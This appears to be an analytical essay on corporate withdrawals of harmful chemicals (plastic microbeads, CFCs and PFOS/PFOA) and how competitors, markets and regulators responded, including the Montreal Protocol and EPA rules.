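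Unilever announced in December 2012, before the Great Lakes results were published, that it would remove plastic scrub beads from all its products worldwide by January 1, 2015. It was under pressure from Dutch environmental groups. Over roughly the next year, Johnson & Johnson, Procter & Gamble, Colgate-Palmolive and L'Oréal made similar commitments, with deadlines as late as 2017. These were real unilateral withdrawals, unlike Diamond's. The large rivals followed Unilever instead of competing for its customers. Ground nutshells, salt, silica and wax beads could replace the plastic, and a company that kept using it risked being singled out by campaigners.

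### The dispute over "biodegradable" beads

Illinois passed the first state ban on plastic microbeads in June 2014. Manufacture had to stop by the end of 2017 and sales a year later, with an extra year for nonprescription drugs such as acne washes. The dates fitted the timetable the big companies had already set themselves, and their trade association, the Personal Care Products Council, supported the law.

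The definition was more contentious because the Illinois law banned only "non-biodegradable" plastic and did not say what biodegradable meant. Some plastics made from plants, such as polylactic acid, break down in the heat of an industrial composter but last a long time in a cold lake. A manufacturer could therefore replace polyethylene with another plastic that behaved much the same way in the water. Environmental groups called this a loophole. The industry answered that a ban on every plastic would discourage companies from developing materials that did degrade.

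Several states copied the Illinois approach, but California did not. After a bill failed there in 2014, the legislature passed one in 2015 that covered plastic beads even if they were biodegradable, starting in 2020. The trade association had opposed the stricter wording. Companies now faced different definitions and deadlines in different states, and California was too large a market to ignore.

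This gave the industry a strong reason to want a single federal rule. Congress passed the Microbead-Free Waters Act with almost no opposition, and President Obama signed it on December 28, 2015. Like California's law, the act has no exemption for biodegradable plastic, but it took effect sooner. Manufacture of rinse-off cosmetics with plastic beads had to end by July 2017 and shipment to stores by July 2018. Both deadlines were a year later for nonprescription drugs. In return, the industry got a uniform rule, because the act forbids states to set different restrictions on beads in these products.

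The act also applies only to particles meant to scrub or clean the body in products that people rinse off. It does not cover makeup, lotions, household cleaners or industrial abrasives. It also does not address the fibers that synthetic clothes shed in the wash or the particles that wear off tires, both much larger sources of small plastic. Like the match tax, it ended one use of a material that other industries kept using.

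### Why the laws came quickly

In both cases the substitute added little to the cost of the product. The safe match cost less than 5 percent more to make, and the abrasive is a small part of the cost of a face scrub. But matches were so alike that a fraction of a cent could decide a sale, so no manufacturer could afford to switch alone. Unilever could go first because people choose a scrub by its brand.

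The number of producers mattered less than one might expect. There were only 16 match factories, but that didn't help them coordinate while one company held the patent. Far more companies sold scrubs, though a handful of multinationals owned many of the leading brands. Once those multinationals had set dates to stop using microbeads, the manufacturers best able to fight a ban had little reason to, and it would also bind the small brands and importers that had promised nothing.

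Congress acted on phosphorus matches a little over fourteen months after Diamond surrendered its patent. On microbeads, Illinois acted eighteen months after Unilever's announcement, and Congress after three years. These intervals look short partly because the concessions came late. American doctors had known about phossy jaw for more than half a century by 1911, and scientists had warned in the 1990s that plastic scrubbers from cosmetics could pollute the sea. By the time each company acted, campaigners were organized and the substitute was already in production, so legislators had little to settle except the wording and the dates.

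## SC Johnson and DuPont give up CFCs

In June 1975 SC Johnson, a family-owned American maker of floor wax and insect spray, took chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) out of its spray cans, three years before US law required it to. In 1988 DuPont, the world's largest manufacturer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them, six months after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production. DuPont kept making the chemicals until the mid-1990s.

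CFCs are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They don't burn, have very low toxicity and hardly react with anything, which made them useful in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning circuit boards. The same stability lets them last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy a great many. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974. James Lovelock's measurements had already shown that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

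### SC Johnson and the aerosol ban

On June 17, 1975, SC Johnson's chief executive, Sam Johnson, announced that the company had removed CFCs from all its production lines. The company's own account, *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols*, reports that company scientists thought the ozone theory might be right, and that one executive wanted to wait for a longer study. SC Johnson replaced the CFCs with propane and isobutane, which are flammable but among the cheapest propellant gases.

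SC Johnson lost some business because of the change. It gave up antiperspirants in Britain, where it had led the market, and left the aerosol business in several other countries. Some of those countries required CFCs, according to an SC Johnson press release (2007). But the new propellants eventually saved the company millions of dollars, so the sacrifice was modest.

Others in the industry were furious. Johnson used to describe a fellow chief executive standing up in a meeting and yelling that Johnson was going to "ruin" the entire industry. SC Johnson had bought full-page advertisements to explain its decision, and its new labels read "no freon or other fluorocarbons claimed to harm the ozone layer". Freon was DuPont's brand name for CFCs, so the company was warning shoppers off the leading supplier's product.

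Other large consumer-goods companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, and New York required warning labels. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expected a federal ban on aerosol uses to cut the country's CFC emissions by about 60 percent. The ban on "non-essential" sprays took effect on October 15, 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that releases from aerosols had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977.

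SC Johnson wasn't responsible for the whole drop, since state laws and the expected federal ban were also pushing companies away from CFCs. But its exit was harder to offset than a supplier's. When a supplier quits, a rival can take over its customers. SC Johnson was a buyer, so only other spray makers could have made up for the lost demand, and their customers were turning against CFCs too.

The gains didn't last outside the United States. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, report that world output of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, fell by about 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, or roughly a quarter in all, then grew by about 6 percent a year until 1987. They conclude that foreign producers moved to capture part of the Americans' former market. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers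 lost about 20 percent of the world market. According to a 1987 trade article quoted in a court transcript published by McSpotlight (1994), American companies complained that acting alone had eliminated jobs at home and barely reduced emissions worldwide.

CFCs were too cheap to be worth shipping far, so each region mostly made its own. American producers lost world market share mainly because their own customers stopped buying, while European companies went on filling European spray cans as before. The later growth came largely from refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. Market capture therefore probably doesn't describe most of these changes. Auffhammer and colleagues' statistical model can't establish whether it does, because it has only 30 annual observations and treats all producers outside the United States as one.

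The aerosol episode also damaged the CFC business. American factories had too much capacity, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, so DuPont had less to lose when it later considered leaving the business.

### DuPont's pledge and its abandoned research

On June 30, 1975, thirteen days after SC Johnson's announcement, DuPont placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* saying it was "prepared to stop production" of any CFC that "reputable evidence" showed to be a health hazard through ozone depletion. *Du Pont*, a hostile account from Greenpeace, quotes the pledge. Like Ethyl, which had made much the same promise about leaded gasoline fifty years earlier, DuPont left itself to judge whether the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that industries connected with CFCs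 employed 200,000 Americans.

DuPont spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. It published its findings in 1980 and then stopped the search. The Environmental Protection Agency had just proposed to extend regulation beyond aerosols, and DuPont responded by helping to organize a lobby of CFC producers and users, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The threat of wider regulation soon faded because the Reagan administration disliked new rules and the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent.

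Without regulation, the substitutes had no market. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) notes that manufacturers expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". The match manufacturers had faced the same problem with a much smaller cost difference.

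In 1985 British scientists reported that a deep hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica each spring. No model had predicted it, and nobody yet knew whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of the evidence. World CFC production was growing again, and continued growth led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. They recommended holding production at its existing level.

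DuPont's senior managers agreed. In September 1986 the company circulated a statement that still saw no immediate hazard in current emissions but now supported a worldwide limit under a United Nations treaty, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". DuPont estimated that substitutes could be on sale in volume within roughly five years, given the right incentives. Once the industry had conceded this, the EPA and environmental groups could demand a complete phase-out within ten years, although DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30.

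### From the treaty to the announcement

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It required industrial countries to cut production and consumption of five CFCs to half their 1986 levels by 1999. On the day of the signing, a research aircraft flew from southern Chile into the ozone hole. As it entered, ozone plummeted and chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose to about 500 times its normal level, according to the chemistry magazine C&EN (1988). Scientists confirmed the expedition's findings at a conference in November.

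In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to honor its 1975 pledge. Heckert refused on March 4. He repeated the pledge, but wrote that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On March 15 the Ozone Trends Panel, a large international group of scientists working with NASA, reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the populated northern hemisphere, by 1.7 to 3 percent over the year and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed immediately recommended that DuPont stop making CFCs, and on March 24 the company announced that it would.

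DuPont had announced only that it would stop producing CFCs as substitutes became available, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the ozone debate. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported that DuPont had given no timetable, while 15 makers of foam containers were promising to switch by the end of the year. DuPont soon set a goal of stopping by the turn of the century. In early 1990 it was still producing half the CFCs used in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Du Pont Does 'The Right Thing' For the Ozone*.

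DuPont later brought its phase-out date forward. *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, published in the Los Angeles Times in October 1991, reported a new date of 1996, which DuPont later moved to 1994. The US government then asked it to keep producing CFCs for another year. About 140 million American cars had air conditioners that needed CFCs, and carmakers warned that servicing them would become expensive. Falkner describes the request as highly embarrassing for the government and the producers, which had been working together to speed up the phase-out.

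### What DuPont could gain or lose

In the mid-1970s DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It dominated a global market that the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued at $2.7 billion a year in 1988. But CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, at below-average profit margins, so the company could lose the whole business without much damage.

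The substitutes looked much more lucrative. DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12, and only a few large companies had the skills and money to make them. Customers could afford the difference. A refrigerator held about half a pound of CFCs, which cost roughly 50 cents in 1990, before tax. At ten times the price, the replacement would have added less than five dollars to the cost of the appliance. But no refrigerator maker would pay even that while CFCs were still available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

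Restricting CFCs was also profitable in itself, because a cap on production makes a product scarce. The EPA projected that the five American producers would gain about $7 billion from the treaty and the resulting shortages. DuPont's CFC profits rose by 50 percent in 1987 alone, according to an analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*. A decade-long phase-out would let the company collect some of these profits while it developed replacements. Congress took back part of the windfall with a tax of $1.37 a pound, more than the chemical cost.

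### Why DuPont changed its position

Maxwell and Briscoe explain DuPont's support for international limits mainly by profit, although they also include the political shock of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. They argue that limits would turn a stagnant bulk business into a high-margin one in which DuPont's research gave it an advantage. On this account, DuPont was raising its rivals' costs, since small producers couldn't easily follow. The timing of the research supports their view. DuPont dropped it when regulation looked unlikely, revived it in 1986, and spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989.

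Patent counts make it unlikely that DuPont was hiding finished CFC substitutes before the 1987 treaty. European producers suspected at the time that it was, and the story has been popular since the 1980s. Dugoua counted US patents that mention any of 14 potential substitutes. Companies with finished inventions should have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty was signed, but patenting was flat before 1987 and then climbed gradually. From 1988 to 1992 each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than similar industrial chemicals would predict, up from an average of about five before the treaty. A second method gave a smaller increase, of about 135 percent. Because the counts cover all companies, they can't rule out a modest lead for DuPont.

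DuPont was therefore betting on substitutes it didn't yet have. Its best candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, contained no chlorine, but in 1988 it still faced at least five years of safety tests. The company had recently given up a promising solvent for the electronics industry because it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. Maxwell and Briscoe's argument still holds, because it requires only that DuPont expected to profit. But that expectation was partly wrong. Instead of waiting for DuPont, electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, which took away the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

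Fear of rules that would bind only American companies is, I think, a better explanation for the change in 1986.

The 1978 aerosol ban had shrunk DuPont's sales while its European competitors kept theirs. By 1986 EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and the head of the Alliance thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted, and a treaty would at least apply to everyone. DuPont made its support conditional on assurances from American officials that the terms would give European producers no advantage. The profit motive alone doesn't explain why DuPont asked for such a slow transition, since a faster one would have opened the market for substitutes sooner.

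Neither motive explains what changed between March 4 and March 24, 1988. The prices, the substitutes and the treaty were the same on both dates, but the panel's report was new. Heckert said afterwards that the company acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Another DuPont manager, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may be true, but managers had already worked through the commercial case in 1986. Falkner also points out that the report was not conclusive about CFCs and contained no particular policy recommendation, so DuPont could have kept defending the treaty's 50 percent cut, as most CFC users did.

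Reputation also mattered to DuPont, whose vice president for external affairs argued that if the company hesitated, other producers would announce their exits first and get the credit. It is less likely that DuPont had become more cautious in general, since when 3M later stopped making PFOA, a hazardous chemical that DuPont bought from it, DuPont began making its own. Most plausibly, fear of American rules and hope of new profits moved DuPont toward limits on CFCs in 1986, and the science and the race for credit then determined when it announced its exit.

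### How competitors and investors responded

DuPont's competitors followed, though not all at once. Britain's ICI played down the news, saying it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear. But within a week it had reaffirmed its work on alternatives and planned a rapid increase in investment, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988). By August two of the other four American producers, Pennwalt and Allied-Signal, had said they would leave the business too, without giving dates. France's Atochem had opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations, but it then accepted it and began joint research with Allied-Signal. Japanese companies were also working on substitutes.

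The German company Hoechst eventually overtook DuPont in phasing out CFCs. In December 1988, after a parliamentary commission called for a 95 percent cut, Hoechst endorsed a phase-out. In April 1989 it set a deadline of 1995, as did Solvay, the only other producer in Germany. Hoechst finished in 1994, before any other chemical company. CFCs made up only 0.5 percent of its sales, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable specialties.

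Producers competed hard over substitutes but shared the cost of testing them. Thirteen companies founded joint programs on toxicity and environmental effects in late 1987 and early 1988, and membership later grew to seventeen.

James Wilbur, a chemical analyst at Smith Barney, thought DuPont's commitment should turn out to be good business, but one analyst's approval is weak evidence of how investors in general reacted. The share price would not have revealed much either. An event study estimates an announcement's effect on a share price after subtracting the market's general movement, and the effect of losing a product worth 2 percent of revenue over a decade would be hard to detect that way.

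### The treaty tightens

The EPA's administrator, Lee Thomas, called DuPont's announcement an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could soon be available. This is close to Denicolò's model, in which a leading company's move shows a regulator that a ban is affordable. Six months later, Thomas called for a complete phase-out (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end the main CFCs by 2000, and President Bush adopted the same date a day later, provided that safe substitutes were available. The treaty's members then tightened it twice, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the deadlines for industrial countries. HCFCs are substitutes that still contain chlorine but do much less damage to ozone.

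| Agreement | Main CFCs | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half of 1986 levels by 1999 | no limit |
| London, 1990 | end by 2000 | voluntary end by 2040, or 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | end by 1996 | end by 2030 |

Falkner calls DuPont's 1988 announcement the key event in the shift from reducing CFCs to eliminating them. It broke the industry's common front and made a total ban look practical. The tighter limits agreed in London and Copenhagen count as follow-on regulation, but DuPont's withdrawal was only one of several reasons for them. Scientific findings kept getting worse, Germany pushed the rest of Europe toward stricter controls, and CFC users moved away from the chemicals faster than anyone expected. World consumption of CFC-113, the solvent that had looked hardest to replace, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

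DuPont did not always want the treaty to move faster. Before the London meeting, the European Community proposed ending CFCs by 1997, which DuPont doubted was feasible. The United States and Japan held out for 2000, and the meeting settled on that date. In January 1990, Bedsole warned Congress against early limits on HCFCs, with which DuPont hoped to meet as much as 40 percent of future demand. He argued that such limits would lead users to keep their CFC equipment longer. This was partly true, but DuPont was also protecting its new product, much as it had once protected CFCs. Congress limited HCFCs anyway. In 1991, as evidence of ozone loss grew, DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the CFC timetable.

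### Why rivals couldn't fill the gap

Without a treaty, DuPont's departure would probably have achieved little. CFCs were cheap and hard to replace in refrigeration, so buyers would have kept buying them, and other producers had spare capacity. If DuPont supplied a quarter of the world market, rivals' supply elasticity was 2 and the demand elasticity was 0.2, then by the displacement formula rivals would have replaced about 88 percent of its output. These elasticities are only illustrative, but in August 1988 an official of the association for the American refrigeration industry, which bought CFCs, also suspected that other companies would be willing to make them if DuPont stopped.

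The Protocol prevented most of this by capping each country's production. The European Community also set limits for individual companies. A producer already at its limit couldn't expand, however high the price rose, so its supply elasticity was effectively zero.

That left countries outside the treaty, where a company could have built new factories and exported to everyone else. The trade rules were designed to stop this. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, and the treaty threatened a ban on products containing CFCs or made with them. Industrial countries used more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs, so a factory in a country that stayed out would have lost most of its possible customers. Dugoua argues that these rules made the treaty economically binding, and they also gave countries a reason to join. Britain's environment minister conceded that restricting imports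 from non-members would be difficult but not impossible to administer.

The treaty's larger gap was its treatment of developing countries, which got extra time and could increase their use of CFCs from a low level. In a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), the British MP Michael Stern warned that China alone could raise world production by half under this exemption. The London meeting responded with a fund to help poorer countries switch, but didn't require DuPont and the other producers to license their technology. DuPont's own promise also left out developing countries. In 1992 it advertised that it would stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the "US and other developed countries".

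Even so, world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade of the treaty. Developing countries had to stop by 2010. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators found foam manufacturers using illegally produced CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the substitutes. The Chinese government cracked down on the producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

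## 3M stops making PFOS and PFOA, then all PFAS

On May 16, 2000, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA, two long-lasting chemicals used in Scotchgard stain repellents, food wrappers, firefighting foam and the production of Teflon. No treaty capped rivals' output of either chemical at the time, as one had for CFCs when DuPont stopped making them. DuPont, which had been buying PFOA from 3M, soon began making its own. Other producers did not come close to replacing 3M's PFOS output, although Chinese production grew. In December 2022, still facing lawsuits over PFOS and PFOA, 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS, the family that includes both chemicals, by the end of 2025.

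### What the chemicals are for

PFAS, short for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are synthetic chemicals containing chains of carbon atoms with fluorine attached. The bond between carbon and fluorine is so strong that the chains resist heat, oil, water and bacteria. This resistance makes PFAS useful and is also why people call them "forever chemicals". PFOS and PFOA, two of the thousands of PFAS, each have eight carbon atoms.

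3M sold relatively little PFOS itself. It made a starting material called POSF and used it to build larger molecules that can break down into PFOS in the environment. ITRC's *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, a guide from a coalition of state regulators, reports that about 41 percent of this output went into coatings for paper and packaging, 36 percent into protective treatments for textiles, leather and carpets, 19 percent into industrial uses such as metal plating, and only about 3 percent into firefighting foam.

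PFOA made up less than 5 percent of 3M's production of eight-carbon chemicals. Manufacturers used nearly all of it as a processing aid in making fluoropolymers, the family of plastics that includes Teflon. Little of it stayed in the finished plastic, so most of the pollution came from factories.

### What 3M had found

3M discovered traces of PFOS in blood from the general public while monitoring the health of its own workers. Researchers then found it in fish, birds and marine mammals around the world. Laboratory rats that were supposed to be unexposed also had it, because their feed contained fish meal.

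On the day of the announcement, Charles Auer of the EPA sent other governments a summary of the evidence, *Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000). He wrote that the human body takes about four years to get rid of half its PFOS. In a two-generation rat study, a daily dose of 0.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed many of the second generation's young, and higher doses killed all the young of the first generation. Auer called such second-generation effects very unusual.

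3M replied that people were exposed to far smaller amounts than the rats. In an e-mail to colleagues at 3M, *The New York Times Article Today about the EPA's Version of Why*, Sloan (2000) joked that he would have to eat half a pound a day of a 3M product used on hamburger wrappers to match the rats' dose. But comparing daily doses is misleading for a chemical that leaves the body so slowly. If its half-life is four years, someone who takes in a steady daily amount eventually carries about 2,100 days' worth. The EPA's estimates suggested that workers, and possibly the public, had too small a margin of safety, though Auer stressed that the estimates were very uncertain.

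### Why 3M left

3M said its products were safe and that it was acting on principles of responsible environmental management. EPA officials told the *New York Times* that they had pressed 3M for a solution and would have taken steps to remove the chemical from the market if the company had not acted.

The EPA would have had trouble carrying out that threat. The Toxic Substances Control Act let it ban a chemical already in use only after showing an "unreasonable risk" and weighing the costs and the available substitutes. The agency had spent nearly ten years and compiled 45,000 pages to ban asbestos this way, and an appeals court threw the ban out. Auer conceded in his summary that regulating PFOS would have been "difficult and time consuming at best".

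Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, argues that the Toxic Substances Control Act posed little threat to 3M, and concludes from this that the company mainly wanted to do the right thing. The people he interviewed at 3M and the EPA thought so too, as did a former environmental campaigner. He adds that 3M approached the EPA before it had to. But his case that the law posed little threat is stronger than his case for 3M's good intentions. In 2006 3M paid about $1.5 million to settle EPA charges under the same act, including charges that it had reported evidence of risk late.

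The EPA could also put pressure on 3M through publicity. Higgins notes that an official label of "persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic" would have grouped Scotchgard with DDT. Liability probably also mattered more than he allows. A plaintiff only has to show that harm was more likely than not, which is a much lower standard of proof than the EPA faced, and each further year of production would have added more of a pollutant that never breaks down. A 3M representative told Higgins that the company was not really worried about liability. Higgins thought PFOS was unlikely ever to be designated a hazardous substance under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay for cleanups, but the EPA designated both PFOS and PFOA in 2024.

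The exit was cheap at the time. 3M (2000) estimated that the affected products made up about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, and that the exit would require a one-time charge of around $200 million. About 1,500 of its 71,000 employees had jobs connected with the products.

edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons* reports that 3M's shares rose by $4.125, or nearly 5 percent, on the day of the announcement, closing at $90.06. Some commentators attributed the rise to relief about future lawsuits. But two days later the shares were only $1.125 above their price before the announcement, so almost three-quarters of the gain had gone. Neither figure allows for movements in the wider market, so they show little more than that investors didn't punish 3M for leaving.

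### DuPont makes its own PFOA

3M's departure left DuPont without its long-standing supplier of PFOA, and by 2002 DuPont was making the chemical itself. DuPont had doubts about PFOA before 3M left. Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) describes a 1993 memo in which the company welcomed a possible alternative that built up 32 to 53 times less in the livers of male mice.

DuPont began making PFOA at its plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, in the fall of 2002, according to *Fayetteville PFOA Exposure Assessment Report*, an internal study by Dawson, Kennedy and colleagues. The company took regular blood samples from workers and said it wanted to keep their exposure as low as possible. At first, workers in the area where the PFOA was purified did not have to wear special protective equipment. Air sampling then found PFOA there, so in early 2003 DuPont walled off the area and required respirators.

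According to the PFAS Project, DuPont told state officials that PFOA had also reached the groundwater under the plant three months after production started. The public didn't find out until 2005.

This is a clear case of market capture, although it was the customer that replaced the supplier, in about two and a half years. Teflon production continued, and some of the pollution moved from 3M's sites to the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to towns downstream. Total PFOA pollution probably still fell. *Polyfluoroalkyl Chemicals in the U.S. Population* cites a report that worldwide emissions dropped by more than half between 1999 and 2004. If that is right, the remaining producers were releasing less than 3M and its customers had.

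DuPont switched around 2009 to a substitute, GenX. It leaves the body faster than PFOA, but the North Carolina journalist Greg Barnes reports that a federal study found low doses of GenX did nearly the same harm to pregnant mice as PFOA. Chemours, which DuPont spun off to run the plant and other businesses, has had to provide bottled water or filters to more than 3,000 homeowners nearby.

### Who replaced the PFOS

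3M was far more important to the supply of PFOS, as the only American producer and the maker of 80 to 90 percent of the world's POSF-based chemicals. 3M's *Phase-out Plan for POSF-Based Products* (2000) estimates its worldwide POSF output for that year at 8.1 million pounds, or about 3,700 tonnes. At that market share, its rivals together made roughly 400 to 900 tonnes. Auer listed possible factories in Italy, Germany, Japan and Russia.

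3M planned to cut production of these chemicals to 12.3 percent of the 2000 level in 2001 and 4.5 percent in 2002, then stop. It reserved the remaining output for uses, mostly industrial, that protected health or safety, had no substitute yet, or met a government requirement. It also decided to drop the six- and ten-carbon versions, because the reasons for stopping applied to them too.

Chinese production was negligible before 2000, then rose sharply and peaked around 2010, but it remained small by 3M's standards. Song, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)*, estimate that China made 3,601 tonnes of PFOS from 1985 to 2023, slightly less than 3M's POSF output in 2000 alone. (The two tonnages are comparable because PFOS and POSF molecules weigh almost the same.) Even if China had made all of it from 2003 onward, the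 average would be about 170 tonnes a year, less than 5 percent of 3M's output in 2000.

Only part of that growth replaced 3M's production. China exported only about 16 percent of its PFOS, and the largest domestic use was in metal plating, where PFOS suppresses toxic mist. Chinese industry was expanding quickly and would have needed more PFOS even if 3M had kept making it, though 3M might have supplied some of it.

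Producers elsewhere don't seem to have replaced 3M's output either. A global inventory summarized by the Food Packaging Forum found that most PFOS emissions occurred between 1958 and 2002, and that emissions fell substantially after that. By early 2017, China was the only country known to be making PFOS.

Displacement was low partly because 3M's rivals were so small, as the displacement formula predicts. Buyers could also switch to alternatives without PFOS, which 3M and several competitors had introduced within months of the announcement. 3M's own replacement used a four-carbon chain. Competitors could therefore win 3M's customers without making PFOS. Customers had also learned from the leading manufacturer that PFOS was in people's blood, which probably made it harder to sell.

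Many of the substitutes are still PFAS. In 2003–2004 the breakdown product of 3M's replacement appeared in less than 0.5 percent of blood samples from Americans, while PFOS appeared in more than 98 percent. But short-chain PFAS are harder to filter out of drinking water. *Perfluoroalkyl and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances in the Environment* cites studies that found much higher levels of one of these short-chain chemicals in water and air, most likely because manufacturers had switched to them.

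### The rules that followed

The EPA responded first with significant new use rules, which require a company to notify the agency and wait for its review before it starts making or importing a listed chemical for a use that is not already under way. The agency couldn't apply such a rule to 3M's products while 3M was still selling them, because the use wouldn't have been new. 3M's withdrawal removed that obstacle and largely avoided the problem that had made a ban so difficult, since a company that wanted to restart production now had to notify the EPA first.

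These rules are the clearest case of regulation following 3M's decision. In July 2000, less than two months after the announcement, 3M's plan already mentioned regulations that the EPA was going to propose that summer. 3M had no reason to oppose them, but it asked the agency to allow for its remaining sales in 2001 and 2002. The EPA finalized a series of these rules between 2002 and 2020. In 2012 no company reported making PFOS in the United States or importing it above the reporting threshold of 25,000 pounds. The 2020 rule added restrictions on imported products containing certain PFAS, which the EPA said would help companies that had already stopped using them compete on equal terms.

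PFOA needed a different approach because other companies were still making and using it. In January 2006 the EPA invited eight companies, including DuPont and 3M, to join a voluntary stewardship program. They agreed to cut factory emissions and the PFOA content of their products by 95 percent by 2010, and to work toward eliminating PFOA and related longer-chain chemicals by 2015. According to the EPA, all eight met both targets. But the program did not bind companies outside it, and imported goods could still contain PFOA.

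3M's withdrawal did little to bring about the program, except that 3M's blood data had drawn attention to the whole family of chemicals. The program was needed partly because DuPont had replaced 3M as a producer. DuPont was also under direct pressure because it had agreed a month earlier to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA charges that it had withheld information about PFOA's risks.

The Stockholm Convention, a United Nations treaty on long-lasting pollutants, restricted PFOS in 2009 but still allowed it in metal plating, semiconductors, aircraft hydraulic fluid, insect bait and several other uses. In 2019 members removed several of these exceptions and listed PFOA for elimination, again with some exemptions. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

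3M's exit probably made the PFOS listing easier. The company's research supplied much of the early evidence, and on the day 3M announced its exit, EPA (2000) promised to ask foreign governments and other manufacturers to support a wider phase-out. By 2009, governments were restricting a chemical that its largest producer had stopped making seven years earlier. But the listing took nine years and came only after the PFOS industry had grown in China. The eight companies contributed more than 3M to the later PFOA listing, because they had shown by 2015 that they could make fluoropolymers without PFOA.

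China ratified the treaty and restricted production of both chemicals in 2011, according to OECD's *People's Republic of China*. In 2014, China banned PFOS except for permitted uses. Song and colleagues report that it banned making or using either chemical at the end of 2023.

### Blood and emissions

The best U.S. data come from a national health survey that has tested people's blood for PFAS since 1999. ATSDR, a federal health agency, reports that average PFOS fell by more than 85 percent between 1999–2000 and the late 2010s, and PFOA by more than 70 percent. EPA's *PFAS in women* (2025) reports that median PFOS in women of childbearing age fell from 24 to 2.3 nanograms per milliliter by 2017–2020, a drop of about 90 percent.

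The timing of the decline supports a large role for 3M's exit. *Trends in Serum Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substance (PFAS) Concentrations* finds that PFOS levels fell by an average of 21.3 percent with each two-year round of the survey, which means they halved roughly every 5.8 years. Auer's estimate implies that they would have halved in about four years if people had stopped taking in PFOS altogether. Most of the exposure therefore seems to have ended, though some continued, perhaps from old carpets, food and water.

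PFOA levels in people's blood declined less evenly, falling steeply until 2003–2004, leveling off until 2007–2008, and then falling again. This fits the history well, since the first drop followed 3M's exit, the plateau came while DuPont and others carried on, and the second drop came under the stewardship program. Some of 3M's coatings had contained PFOA as an impurity, which may explain why blood levels fell even though DuPont had replaced the supply.

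PFNA, a related nine-carbon chemical, is a rough comparison because the stewardship program covered it but 3M's phase-out did not. PFNA levels in Americans' blood rose until 2009–2010 and then slowly declined, so the fall in PFOS up to that point was not part of a general decline in PFAS.

The Chinese data are much less certain. Two inventories published in 2026 estimate emissions by multiplying production and use by the fraction thought to escape. One is by Song and colleagues, and the other is *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China’s air, water and soil*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues.

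| Emissions in China | Song and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 155.9 tonnes in 2009, 69.9 in 2023 | 49 tonnes in 2016, 5.2 in 2021 |
| PFOA | 47.5 tonnes in 2009, then falling | 75 tonnes in 2016, 0.31 in 2021 |

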